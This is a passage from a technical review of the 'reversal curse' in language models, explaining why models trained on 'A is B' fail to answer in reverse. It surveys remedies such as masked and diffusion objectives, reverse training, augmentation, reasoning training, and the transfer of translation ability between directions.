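The 1 in the lower left represents the forward fact that Alice's husband is Bob, and the other two 1s come from the identity sentences. With g = 0, the nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24. With g = 1, both columns are the same and the norm falls to 2, so the simplest matrix that fits the data also contains the reversal. Without the identity sentences, the diagonal 1s become 0 and the norm is 1 + |g|, which is smallest at g = 0. The full proof covers two or more couples and shows that the right answer gets the highest score.

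The proof assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact negative of the vector for "husband". Ma and colleagues defend this as an idealised version of what a model learns in pretraining. In effect, the model already represents the two relations as opposites and lacks only the link between the two people.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, on 100 invented couples. The plain sentences ("The name of Alice is Alice") failed completely, but a reworded version worked. It consisted of statements that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and the name of Bob is Bob, with the statement about Alice's husband repeated six times. When asked for the wife of Bob, the model answered correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 0% after training on forward facts alone. A similar experiment on parents and children gave almost the same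 result.

The reworded version may work partly because it makes "Alice" the right answer to a question about a wife, whereas in the forward facts her name appears only in the question. Bob's name still never comes before hers, so the reworded version doesn't include the reversal itself.

The rest of the errors have at least two sources. The model can learn a shortcut from the sentence about Alice's husband and repeat whatever name follows "wife". Early in training it answered almost every test question this way, saying that the wife of Bob is Bob, and it never completely stopped doing so. Accuracy also fell as the names got longer, from nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers to about 50% for names of two tokens and 10% for names of three.

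As with the family trees, accuracy depended on weight decay. It was 12% with weight decay at 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The theory predicts that some weight decay helps, because it pushes this kind of layer towards a small nuclear norm.

### Hiding the name

The toy model also suggests making b the input and a the target, which is a more direct remedy. A training method can do this without rewriting the sentence if it hides the name and has the model predict it from the other words.

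Lv and colleagues tested this on GLM, a family of models that can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. They fine-tuned GLM with each objective on the examples about invented celebrities in which the name comes first.

| Model | Training method | Same order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | next-token prediction | 69.3% | 0% |
| GLM-2B | filling in blanks | 72.0% | 88.0% |
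| GLM-10B | next-token prediction | 72.0% | 0% |
| GLM-10B | filling in blanks | 63.3% | 74.0% |

The model and the facts stay the same in each comparison, so the difference must come from the training method. (Exact matching again lowers the forward scores, which depend on long descriptions.)

In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) treat reversal as one case of a wider problem. A model could predict the D tokens of a text in D! different orders (D × (D−1) × … × 1). Next-token training uses only the left-to-right order, and predicting well in that order doesn't guarantee predicting well in the others.

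Hiding tokens during training helps only if it sometimes hides the whole name. BERT, an early language model, trained with about 15% of its tokens hidden. At a fixed rate, part of a long name usually stays visible, so the model can complete the name from that part without using the fact. Kitouni and colleagues compared training methods on invented pairs of keys and values, each two tokens long. Next-token prediction scored 100% forwards and 0% in reverse, while hiding tokens at a fixed rate scored 21% forwards and 22% in reverse. When the share of hidden tokens varied at random between none and all, the model scored 100% in both directions.

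The variable rate also worked on 10,000 invented biographies, though less well. The model could give a person's full name from their birth date 68% of the time, compared with 0% after next-token training. The reverse score kept rising long after the forward score had reached 100%, so an experiment that stops at that point could miss most of the effect.

### Why masked diffusion models do better

Masked diffusion language models train in a similar way. They generate text by filling in a row of blanks over several steps, and they learn by reconstructing sentences in which a random share of the tokens is hidden. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to predict A from B, which seems to be enough for it to learn the reverse direction.

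*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that training a model to recover A from "___ is B" doesn't quite train it to answer the reverse question, "B is ___". The blank has moved from before B to after it, and the model might learn to recover A only when the blank comes first.

The paper's explanation separates the associations a model stores from how it distributes attention. In a one-layer model, a visible token B adds α × Y to the score of A at the blank. Y measures how strongly B supports A as an answer, and α is the share of attention that the blank gives to B. Most modern models use relative positional encodings, which affect only α, so Y is the same whether B is to the left or right of the blank. Training with A hidden raises Y, just as making b the input in the toy model would fill column b.

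The reverse question can use the stored link only if the blank also attends to B when B is on its other side. For RoPE, the most common relative encoding, the paper proves that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average, with a correlation of at least 0.337 when B is up to 50 tokens away on either side. The proof relies on a statistical assumption about the attention vectors that may not hold in practical models. ALiBi, a simpler encoding that adjusts attention by distance alone, makes the correlation exactly 1.

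The theory therefore predicts that ALiBi should transfer best. It also predicts trouble for absolute encodings, which mix a token's position into what the model stores about it. The paper tested this on one-layer masked diffusion models that differed only in their encoding. The reverse accuracies, for two lengths of sequence, were:

| Positional encoding | 10 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 11.5% | 27.8% |
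| RoPE | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.8% | 99.5% |

All of these models scored above 97% in the trained direction. A one-layer next-token model also learned the trained direction and scored 0% in reverse. This supports the theory more strongly than a correlation would, because changing the one component specified by the theory produced results in the predicted order.

Large models show the same divide between training methods. The paper reports results for two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and three next-token models, all fine-tuned on facts in one direction. On T-REx, a dataset of entities and their descriptions, LLaDA scored 92.3% forwards and 81.5% in reverse, and Dream scored 83.0% and 35.0%. The next-token models scored at least 87% forwards and under 3% in reverse. One of them, Qwen-3.5 4B, was built for reasoning and scored 100% and 0%. On facts about parents and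 children, the diffusion models answered 44–54% of the reverse questions correctly, and the next-token models answered 0.5–16%.

These facts are about real people and things, so pretraining may account for some of the reverse answers, though it could have helped the next-token models too. Dream began as a next-token model, which may be why it does worse than LLaDA on T-REx.

The theory leaves out the meaning of the relation. It explains how a link from B to A remains usable when the word order changes, but not how a model identifies "parent" as the inverse of "child" or avoids reversing a fact that has no valid inverse.

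### One stored fact or two?

Coda-Forno and colleagues investigated whether a model that can answer in both directions has stored one fact that it can use either way or two separate associations.

They compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that hide tokens. One is masked language modelling, as in BERT, where the model sees the text on both sides of each hidden token. The other works with left-to-right models. Each training example contains a copy of the sentence with some tokens hidden, followed by the complete sentence, and the model trains only on predicting the complete one. If the copy hides "femp" in "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model has already read "glon" when it has to predict "femp".

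Both methods produced reversals, whereas next-token training scored close to zero. Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training but never hid the first entity in each sentence, so the model never had to predict it from the second. They still hid the second entity and the words for the relation.

| Facts | Masked language modelling | Hidden copy before the sentence | First entity never hidden |
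|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The middle columns don't compare the two methods fairly on the last two rows, because masked language modelling used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the other method used Gemma-3 4B. The last column is the important one, and it shows that seeing text on both sides of a gap wasn't enough for a reversal on any of the three datasets, because the model had to practise producing the first entity from the second.

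On the three-token facts, sometimes hiding the first entity was nearly enough for the hidden-copy method to work. Every variant that did so gave some correct reversals. Masked language modelling worked reliably only when training hid the first entity in some examples and the second in others.

The prediction target matters even when the direction stays the same. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked language model on forward facts without hiding the second entity, so the model used that entity to predict other tokens but never had to predict it. When asked to complete the same facts, the model produced the second entity 0% of the time. The researchers suggest that leaving prompts out of the loss in supervised fine-tuning may have a similar effect. Including the prompt in the loss didn't help in Berglund and colleagues' experiments, though, presumably because the model predicted the name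 at the start of the sentence, before it had seen the film.

The successful models used the association between two words only in sentences where it was correct, so they had learned more than that the words belong together. For example, after training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never answered "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than.

To see how the models stored the facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded each layer's activity just before the model answered. They compared the activity for each fact with the activity for its reversal using cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. On average across 20 facts, the two were far apart. In the masked language model, the reversal was about as far from the original as an unrelated fact was.

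We would expect some distance between the two vectors, because one question leads to "glon" and the other to "femp", and the activity just before an answer has to reflect which word comes next. Vectors that are far apart can still be related in a regular way, such as by a fixed shift that turns any fact into its reversal. To check for this, the researchers subtracted the vector for each reversal from the vector for the original fact, and did the same for pairs of facts that weren't reversals. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of difference apart.

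For the model trained on hidden copies, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from unrelated facts. For the masked language model, it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same entity. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both models probably hold two separate entries for each fact, organised differently. They acknowledge that the probe could detect only linear structure, so it could have missed a more complicated rule linking the two directions.

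If a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, masking tokens during training corrects its answers without teaching it to reverse facts in general. It would still have to be trained on each new fact in both directions.

### From one layer to large models

An experiment by Wang and Sun shows how much the one-layer proofs depend on their assumptions. They gave each entity and relation its own trainable embedding instead of a written name, and trained standard transformers with 1 to 18 layers on next-token prediction. The models saw facts about one set of entities in both orders and facts about another set in only one order, and they learned to reverse the facts about the second set. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. Even the single-layer models scored between 0.82 and 0.96.

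Each score is a model's best on the test questions during three million training steps, so the results are slightly inflated. But like the family trees, they show that next-token training can produce reversals. They are hard to reconcile with the results for Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer models, which failed on single-token entities too. Wang and Sun used far more entities, at least 2,500 in the two-way set alone. Yet next-token training also failed on the *Latent learning* data, which had plenty of reversals. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

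The failure returned once Wang and Sun gave the entities written names. Each name had two tokens, like a first name and a surname, and ten entities shared each token. Standard transformers scored 0.0% in reverse at every depth tested.

Wang and Sun propose two causes. The first is that a transformer represents an entity in its lower layers when it reads the name but in its upper layers when it is about to produce the name, and nothing forces the two representations to match. The second is that updates for similar names mix with each other.

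To test this, they built a network that predicts an entity's internal representation instead of the tokens of its name, which forces the representations used for reading and producing the name to match. It learned many reversals, but deeper versions did worse, and some scored almost zero when 20 entities shared each token. Adding a memory layer that stores each name almost separately greatly improved the scores, but the same layer did not help a standard transformer. The mismatch between reading and producing a name therefore seems to be the main obstacle, and the mixing of names is a further problem once the mismatch is gone. Ma and colleagues' method also worked worse on longer names, which is consistent with this explanation.

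*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also provides some evidence, from a much larger model with 52 billion parameters. It estimates how much a training text changes the probability that the model completes a prompt with particular words. Texts had a strong influence when their phrases came in the same order as in the prompt and completion, and a much weaker one when the order was flipped. In one example, the model has to name the first president of an invented country, and the flipped text says that Zorald Pfaff was its first president. This text still had some influence, but deleting the phrase about the presidency did not change that influence, so the text made the name more likely without linking it to the office.

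One-layer theory can therefore identify a missing training signal, but it can't set a limit on what large models learn. Training on "A is B" does almost nothing to train a model to produce A from B. This finding is well supported, since Lv and colleagues' comparison and the influence estimates both agree with the hand calculation. Whether a large model can make up for the missing signal depends on factors the proofs leave out, including how the model represents names and how regular its data are.

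A probe can miss a link between two stored directions even when one exists. A more decisive test would be to edit only the forward fact in a model that answers in both directions, then check whether the reverse answer changes too.

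## Reverse data, paraphrases and reasoning as remedies

Every remedy for the reversal curse adds something that ordinary fine-tuning lacks, so its successes and failures help identify what was missing. Masked objectives and the identity bridge, for instance, suggest that ordinary fine-tuning lacks a training signal from the second entity back to the first. Researchers have also tried reversing the training text, rewording it, adding conclusions that follow from it, and teaching the model to reason before it answers.

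### Training on text written backwards

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train a model on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. A shortened version of one of their examples shows how they make the backward copy:

1. Start with "Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer".
2. Run a program that recognises names, and split the sentence into pieces without breaking any name: Cruise / was / born / in / Syracuse, New York / to / Mary Lee Pfeiffer.
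3. Put the pieces in the opposite order: "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse, New York in born was Cruise".
4. Mix the backward copies with the originals and train on both with ordinary next-token prediction.

The model still reads from left to right, but in the backward copy it reads the mother's name first and then has to predict "Cruise". The test questions are in normal English, so the model also has to transfer the association from the backward text. Golovneva and colleagues compare this to learning from a second language.

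Keeping the names whole turns out to be essential. Golovneva and colleagues repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment on invented biographies, giving the model all six details about a person and asking for the name:

| Backward copies | Full name | Surname only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Reversed word by word | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Reversed with names kept whole | 99.0% | 0.3% |

Word-by-word reversal trains the model to write "Forger Briar Anya", so it can give the surname but can't start the name with "Anya". Keeping the names whole has the opposite effect. Both models learned to produce a particular string of words after the details, which is narrower than knowing who the details describe.

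Even with names kept whole, the model scored 0.0% when the question gave only a birth date. A model that had learned who was born on each date could have got about half of these questions right, since some of the people share a birth date. In the backward copies, the name comes after most of the other details, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. Masking a random share of the tokens did better on this question in Kitouni and colleagues' smaller set of biographies, presumably because it sometimes hides almost everything except the date.

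A cheaper version of reverse training needs no program to find the names. It cuts the text at random into pieces of up to a fixed number of tokens and reverses the order of the pieces. Golovneva and colleagues tried both versions when fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on invented celebrities, and tested the facts in the opposite order from the original text:

| Backward copies | Asked for the name | Asked for the description |
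|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Names kept whole | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Random pieces of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

The second row fails on descriptions because the program preserves only names. Random pieces work if they are long enough to contain a whole description. In a smaller model, limiting the pieces to 5 tokens reduced the last score from about 71% to 11%.

The backward copies work even though they don't state the inverse relation (that Pfeiffer's son is Cruise). This suggests that the models could already handle inverse relations and lacked only practice in producing the entities in reverse order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from controlled experiments, in which training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

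### Is backward text worth the computing time?

Reverse training doubles the amount of text a model has to process, and a developer could use the extra computing time to train on new text instead. Golovneva and colleagues therefore compared reverse-trained models with two ordinary ones, pretraining them all at 1.4 billion parameters. The reverse-trained models trained on a trillion tokens in each direction. One ordinary model trained on the same trillion tokens forwards only (the data-matched comparison). The other trained on two trillion tokens forwards, which took as much computing as reverse training but used twice as much original text (the compute-matched comparison).

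They then asked about real celebrities and their parents, counting a success if any of ten attempts was right. The last column is an average over nine standard benchmarks.

| Pretraining | Parent from celebrity | Celebrity from parent | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, 1 trillion tokens | 2.7% | 3.2% | 47.5 |
| Forwards, 2 trillion tokens | 3.9% | 3.9% | 49.4 |
| Both directions, some names kept whole | 3.8% | 10.4% | 47.6 |
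| Both directions, random pieces | 4.5% | 6.6% | 48.8 |

(To save computing, the third model's backward text kept names whole in only 5% of cases and reversed the rest word by word.)

All the celebrity scores are low because the models are small. Still, backward text helped much more with naming the celebrity than another trillion tokens of forward text did. On the general benchmarks, the extra forward text helped more. The data-matched model is a weak comparison on those benchmarks because it had only half as many training updates as the others, which may partly explain its lower average.

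In the most informative test, which combined the two stages, Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned the third model on invented celebrities without backward copies. It scored 0.0% when asked for the names in the reverse direction. The model had learned many individual facts in reverse from a trillion tokens of backward text, but it had not learned a general ability to reverse facts it learned later.

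### Paraphrases that keep the order

Rewording the training text is a much more common form of augmentation, and it greatly improves recall in the trained direction. Allen-Zhu and Li's model reached over 96% forward accuracy when trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person, but only 9.7% when trained on one biography each.

To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read a person's details from the model's internal activity at different points in the biography. After training on single biographies, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the point just before the employer's name. The model seems to have predicted the employer from all the earlier details, such as the birth date and university, rather than from the person's name. After training on five shuffled versions, the classifier was right almost every time as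 soon as the model had read the person's name.

Name-first paraphrases thus train the model to recall the details when given the name, as forward questions require. No number of them trains it to recall the name when given the details, which is what reverse questions require.

In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's datasets, every sentence starts with the person's full name, so from the second sentence onwards the model has to predict the name after reading some of the details. Reverse accuracy still stayed near zero, probably because the model could copy the name from the previous sentence without using the details. To teach the reverse direction, a text therefore has to put the details before the name and not reveal the name earlier.

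Variety matters more than repetition even for ordinary use of a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on one repeated statement for 192 steps instead of 24 did not help it apply the fact or combine it with others. Training on varied restatements did improve its use of the fact.

According to *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a small amount of training on a new form of request also improves recall of other facts that the model never saw in that form. But models that saw thousands of facts in both orders still couldn't reverse facts they had seen in only one order. Similarly, Calderon and colleagues found that rewording questions about Wikipedia facts made no significant difference to recall in any of 104 statistical tests, whereas reversing the questions usually lowered it.

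### Having a model write the missing sentences

Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, and Lampinen and colleagues use this ability to improve the training data. They prompt a model to write down what follows from the training set, add its conclusions to the set, and fine-tune on the expanded set.

Their local prompt gives the model one sentence at a time, with instructions to rephrase it and draw inferences from it. In one of its worked examples, "trillips are taller than zax" becomes "zax are shorter than trillips". Their global prompt contains the whole training set, with instructions to connect one document to the others. The model might then combine a statement that dogs are mammals with one from another document that mammals are warm-blooded.

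On the invented celebrities, the augmented data raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's reverse score from near zero to near perfect, about the same as putting all the facts in the prompt. It also greatly improved results on the nonsense comparisons and syllogisms. On the larger set of connected categories, fine-tuning on augmented data often worked better than putting the facts in the prompt. However, questions about a category remained hard when the training data gave only its parent category.

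Lampinen and colleagues also found that augmentation worked better when they split each document into separate sentences for training. They suggest that a model learns less from a sentence that the preceding text makes easy to predict. A reversed fact placed right after the original is easy to predict, like the repeated names in the biographies.

In this method, the model makes the inference while preparing the data, so the fine-tuned model has already trained on the answer in the right order before it sees the reverse question. Its high scores therefore show that it can learn reversed sentences, as expected, and that a model can write them without a person's help.

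A model that writes its own training data may not write all the sentences that people later need. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) examined models that write questions and answers about their own documents for training. The models kept returning to a few prominent passages, and asking for more questions soon stopped covering new passages. Headings and other formatting also influenced which passages they chose. Giving the model a specific passage each time reduced this bias. Lampinen and colleagues' local prompt similarly has the model work through every sentence.

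### Teaching a model to reason about stored facts

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, leave the facts as they are and teach the model to use them differently. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on new facts, mixed with general data to preserve its other abilities.
2. They fine-tuned it on a few written examples of reasoning about such facts. A separate teacher model wrote these with the facts and correct answers in front of it, and the researchers discarded any that reached a wrong answer.
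3. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to questions whose answers the training documents imply but don't state.

The instructions allow the teacher, at each step of its reasoning, to recall only facts whose subject is the thing under discussion. While discussing France, the teacher may recall the sentence "France's most famous landmark is the Eiffel Tower", but not a sentence that begins with the Eiffel Tower. The student therefore learns to recall facts in the direction in which it read them. The teacher must also include some false recollections and correct them, so that the student learns to catch its own mistakes.

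The first test used nonsense versions of categories and their properties, with 350 categories in 7,140 documents. The model had to list every correct answer to a question and was scored by F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing answers. Chaudhry and colleagues compared reasoning with ordinary fine-tuning and with augmentation by in-context inference. Both baselines also received reinforcement learning, but without reasoning before the answer, so a gain from reasoning couldn't come from the rewards alone.

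Reasoning clearly beat augmentation on syllogisms and on non-strict reversals, where a chain of other facts leads to the answer. On syllogisms, it scored almost as high as having all the documents in the prompt. A syllogism question might ask what follows from a creature being a dog. The model first writes that dogs are mammals. With "mammals" now in its text, it can recall that mammals are warm-blooded, so each step uses a fact in the direction the model learned it.

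Augmentation did better on strict reversals, but probably only because the model-written sentences had included the tested reversals themselves.

Chaudhry and colleagues then tested the same models on a second set of 350 categories, with new names and some different properties. The models had read documents about these categories in the first stage, but neither the augmentation nor the reasoning training had covered them. On these categories, augmentation gave no measurable improvement over fine-tuning, while reasoning did about as well as before. On strict reversals, reasoning scored higher than augmentation but far lower than the models did with the documents in the prompt.

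This comparison is a fair test of transfer to new facts, but it doesn't show that reasoning is always the better choice, because a developer who has the new documents can run the augmentation on them too. The second set also has the same overall structure as the first, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reasoning would transfer to knowledge organised differently.

The reasoning stages hadn't covered any facts about the second set, so the gain there must come from better use of facts the model had already stored. In Li and Liu's terms, this is closer to elicitation than to acquisition. Ordinary reasoning models seem to have some room for this kind of improvement. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling an open model from OpenAI to think step by step raised its recall of trivia by about one percentage point. The same instruction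 didn't help on maths problems, which suggests that by default the model reasons less thoroughly about its stored facts than about maths.

### Proposing names and checking them

For a stricter test, Chaudhry and colleagues used a version of Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities with 120 names, 60 of which appear only before their descriptions. They used 30 of those 60 for the reasoning stages and kept the other 30 for testing.

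The fine-tuning data also included 120 requests for a random name, each answered with one of the 120 names. Without these examples, the model might never have produced some of the names, because they otherwise appeared only at the beginning of a fact.

Ordinary fine-tuning failed even when the model had 16 attempts at each question. With reasoning, the model sometimes succeeded on the first attempt, and more often given several, but it always remained below the score with the facts in the prompt. (A success within 16 attempts is also less useful than it sounds, since someone has to know which attempt is right.)

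Chaudhry and colleagues reproduce one of the successful searches. The question is which record-breaking free-diver swam with the mythical Kraken. The model starts with Cassidy Hammond, recalls that Hammond designed a floating city, and rules Hammond out because an architect isn't a diver. It goes through 22 people this way before it reaches Dominic Mullins, whose description matches. It then checks several more, including another free-diver who has no connection with the Kraken, before answering "Dominic Mullins".

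The model proposes a name, recalls the description that goes with it, and compares that with the question, so it never goes directly from the description to the name. Multiple-choice questions allow the same shortcut by listing the names, but here the model writes the list itself. A model that knows only the forward direction would also need this search to apply Bayes' rule.

The search can fail if the model never proposes the right name, or if it recalls a description wrongly and so rejects the right person or accepts the wrong one. Even the successful search contains apparent recall errors. The model names both Maxwell Alderwood and Anneliese Worley as the author of the same mystery series, and two archaeologists as the discoverer of the same ancient city. These errors did not affect the result because none of these people was a diver.

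A simple calculation shows why long lists make such errors costly. Suppose the model goes through N names in random order and stops at the first apparent match. Let r be the probability that it recognises the right person on reaching them, and f the probability that it wrongly accepts any other person. If k wrong names come first, it succeeds with probability r(1 − f)ᵏ. Averaging over every possible position of the right name gives

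P(success) = r[1 − (1 − f)ᴺ] / (Nf)

With r = 0.9, and values of f invented for illustration, the chances of success are:

| Number of names | 1% false matches | 5% false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 78% | 47% |
| 120 | 53% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.2% |

These figures assume that the model lists every name without repeating any and never runs out of space. The real model repeated four names before it reached Mullins. It also checked more names after finding a match, which can catch some false matches but makes the search even longer.

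The model in the experiment also had only 120 names to choose from, and it had practised producing all of them. The question opened with a made-up word that probably signalled which dataset to search. A question about a real person contains no such signal, though its subject may narrow the search, for example to divers if the question is about a free-diver.

One weakness of this test is that the names used for reinforcement learning and for testing came from the same dataset. During a rewarded search for one celebrity, the model may have rehearsed facts about others who appeared in the test. Chaudhry and colleagues doubt this affected the result, because the model's first-attempt score was close to its score on strict reversals in the second set of categories, where they prevented such overlap.

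### When reasoning helps without a list

Reasoning also helps large models recall real facts, partly for other reasons. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of hard factual questions still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, so the extra computation helps by itself. Real reasoning helped more, and most of its advantage remained when the researchers gave the model only a short list of facts from its reasoning, with statements of the answer removed. Recalling related facts apparently makes the right one easier to recall.

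This makes it hard to tell how a model such as GPT-5 nearly closes its gap between direct and reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning improved GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. The model may be proposing and checking candidates, recalling related facts until the answer comes up, or using pretraining text that stated the fact in the other order.

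In all these cases, the model may recall facts incorrectly. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning using the same model with web search added. Reasoning that contained a false fact was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

Sometimes the training text provides an index that makes a long search unnecessary. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could identify the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This works because Bible texts on the internet have numbers both before and after the verses, so the model can recall either from the other. They suggest adding line numbers to other important documents for the same reason.

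### What each remedy needs in advance

The remedies differ in what a developer has to know or prepare, and in whether they help with facts outside the treated data.

| Remedy | Needed in advance | Effect on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases in the same order | The facts | Better forward recall, no reversal |
| Reverse training | The text, and pieces long enough to hold a whole answer | No reversal of facts learned later in one order |
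| Inferences written by a model | The text, and the kinds of inference that questions will require | No measurable gain on a new set of categories |
| Training in reasoning | Questions with checkable answers, and names the model can propose | Multi-step gains carry over, strict reversals only partly |

The first row is based on another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li. When they reworded the biographies of only some people, forward recall also improved for the others.

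Reverse training and model-written inferences both teach the model the missing direction, but only for the facts they cover. Training in reasoning lets the model answer without having learned that direction, which is why it can help with new facts. It also makes every answer slower and more expensive, whereas the other remedies add time and expense only once, during training.

The best remedy for a strict reversal depends on whether the source text is still available. If it is, a developer can train on a reversed version or put the text in the prompt, and both methods are nearly perfect on the invented celebrities. If the fact exists only in the model's weights, the main option is to search through candidates, which works best when the candidates are few and the model has learned a lot about each one.

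## Training on one translation direction and testing the other

Fine-tuning a model to translate in one direction, unlike training it on an invented fact, may elicit an ability it already has in the other direction. Researchers who tested the untrained direction have found anything from nearly complete transfer to none. The best predictor of transfer seems to be how well the model could translate before fine-tuning.

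Most of these studies score translations from 0 to 100 using either BLEU or COMET. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human translation. COMET is a neural network that rates translations.

### A thousand sentence pairs

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six copies of Meta's Llama-2 7B, each on 1,024 sentence pairs in a single direction. The six directions were German to English, Chinese to English, German to French, and the reverse of each. They tested every model on 11 directions: English to and from Czech, German, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, plus English to Croatian. For comparison, they trained another model on the same number of pairs spread over ten directions.

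The models trained to translate German or Chinese into English could translate all five languages into English, with at least 98.6% of the comparison model's COMET score. Percentages of COMET make models look slightly closer than they are, because even a terrible translation scores above zero. In the same study, output with a BLEU of 3.5 still had a COMET of 44. But the loss here was at most 1.4%, which is less than one and a half points. The training pairs contained no Japanese or Russian, so the model must have learned to read those languages in pretraining.

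When models trained to translate into English had to translate out of it, their scores dropped sharply, often because they repeated the English sentence. Training models to translate out of English and testing them on translating into it also lowered the scores, but by much less.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model trained only to translate into English may learn just to output English, a rule that fits every example in its training data. Following that rule produces a translation when the input is German, but when the input is already in English, the model can copy it.

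These models probably kept the ability to translate out of English. When the researchers replaced the source sentences in the training data with machine translations, models trained to translate into English often became better at translating out of it. The improvement was especially clear with machine-translated Hausa, a language almost absent from Llama-2's pretraining data. A model can't learn to write Chinese or German from poor Hausa, so it must already have been able to write them.

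Flaws in the training data can also transfer between directions. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained a model on English-into-German data in which the German was a word-by-word translation in English word order. When given a German sentence meaning "I find that really annoying" to translate into English, the model produced "The find I honestly said very annoying." The data contained no German-into-English examples, but the model still translated word by word in that direction, and from Chinese as well.

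Putting examples in the prompt gave the opposite result. Without fine-tuning, Llama-2 scored 75.0 on COMET for German into English when the prompt contained three examples in that direction. With three examples of English into German, it scored 44.4, and a single reversed example reduced the score to 56.0. With invented facts, however, models can reverse what is in the prompt but not what they learned in fine-tuning. The two results are compatible because a fact in the prompt contains the answer to the reverse question, whereas a reversed translation example contains none of the answer and demonstrates the wrong output language.

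### When the opposite direction does worst

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) isolated the opposite direction more carefully in *Eliciting the Translation Ability of Large Language Models via Multilingual Finetuning*. They fine-tuned XGLM-7.5B, a model pretrained on 30 languages, on 16 translation directions among seven languages, with about 1,000 sentence pairs per direction. They grouped the test directions by how they related to the training data. The baseline is the original model with eight example translations in its prompt, and the last column shows scores for a model fine-tuned on all 156 directions in the study. All scores are BLEU.

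| Tested direction | Eight examples in the prompt | Tuned on 16 directions | Tuned on all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 14.5 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| Opposite of one in training | 14.5 | 13.7 | 16.8 |
| Both languages in training, but not as a pair | 11.2 | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| Source language not in training | 13.5 | 14.9 | 17.6 |
| Target language not in training | 13.6 | 14.5 | 17.0 |
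| Neither language in training | 14.6 | 15.3 | 18.4 |

The rows cover different languages, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Tuning on 16 directions helped everywhere except in the opposite direction. Translation improved even between language pairs missing from the training data.

A score of 13.7 is still most of what the model scored with eight examples, so it hadn't lost the ability. Li and colleagues found that the model often wrote in the wrong language, and they suspect that it had become used to the order of the languages in training. If Finnish always follows German in the training data, the model can learn to write Finnish after German without using the label that names the target language. It then gets no practice in following a label for the reverse direction.

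The problem disappeared when the researchers increased the number of training directions from 16 to 30. Performance in the opposite directions rose well above the eight-example baseline. None of the added directions involved any of the 13 test languages, so they couldn't have taught the model the missing translations. The model probably had to rely on the labels because it had more combinations of languages to deal with.

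Li and colleagues also separated following the instruction from knowing the languages. They counted four kinds of instruction failure: copying the source, writing in the wrong language, producing far too much or too little text, and getting stuck in repetition. They then scored only the test sentences without such failures. On Russian into French, the original model with examples in its prompt scored 27.0, and a model tuned on 150 pairs of other languages scored 27.5. On Bulgarian into Arabic both scored 11.6, and on Catalan into Tamil the tuned model was slightly worse. Tuning on other languages had made the model more likely to attempt the translation, but had not improved the translations it attempted.

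Stap and Monz (2025), in *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation*, found the same kind of improvement in a different model. They fine-tuned it on all 30 directions among six languages and tested it on six other languages. The share of translations in the wrong language fell from 65% to 31%.

### Two billion tokens in one direction

Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, found no transfer at all. They pretrained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 162 billion tokens of mostly English text, then continued training it on about 2 billion tokens of translations in one direction. Each training example was plain text, with a labelled sentence followed by its labelled translation. They made a separate model for each direction and tested it without examples in the prompt (BLEU):

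| Trained direction | Score in that direction | Opposite direction | Opposite direction, model without translation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English into Indonesian | 44.19 | 0.07 | 1.52 |
| Indonesian into English | 41.91 | 0.02 | 2.49 |
| English into Chinese | 28.51 | 0.01 | 1.30 |
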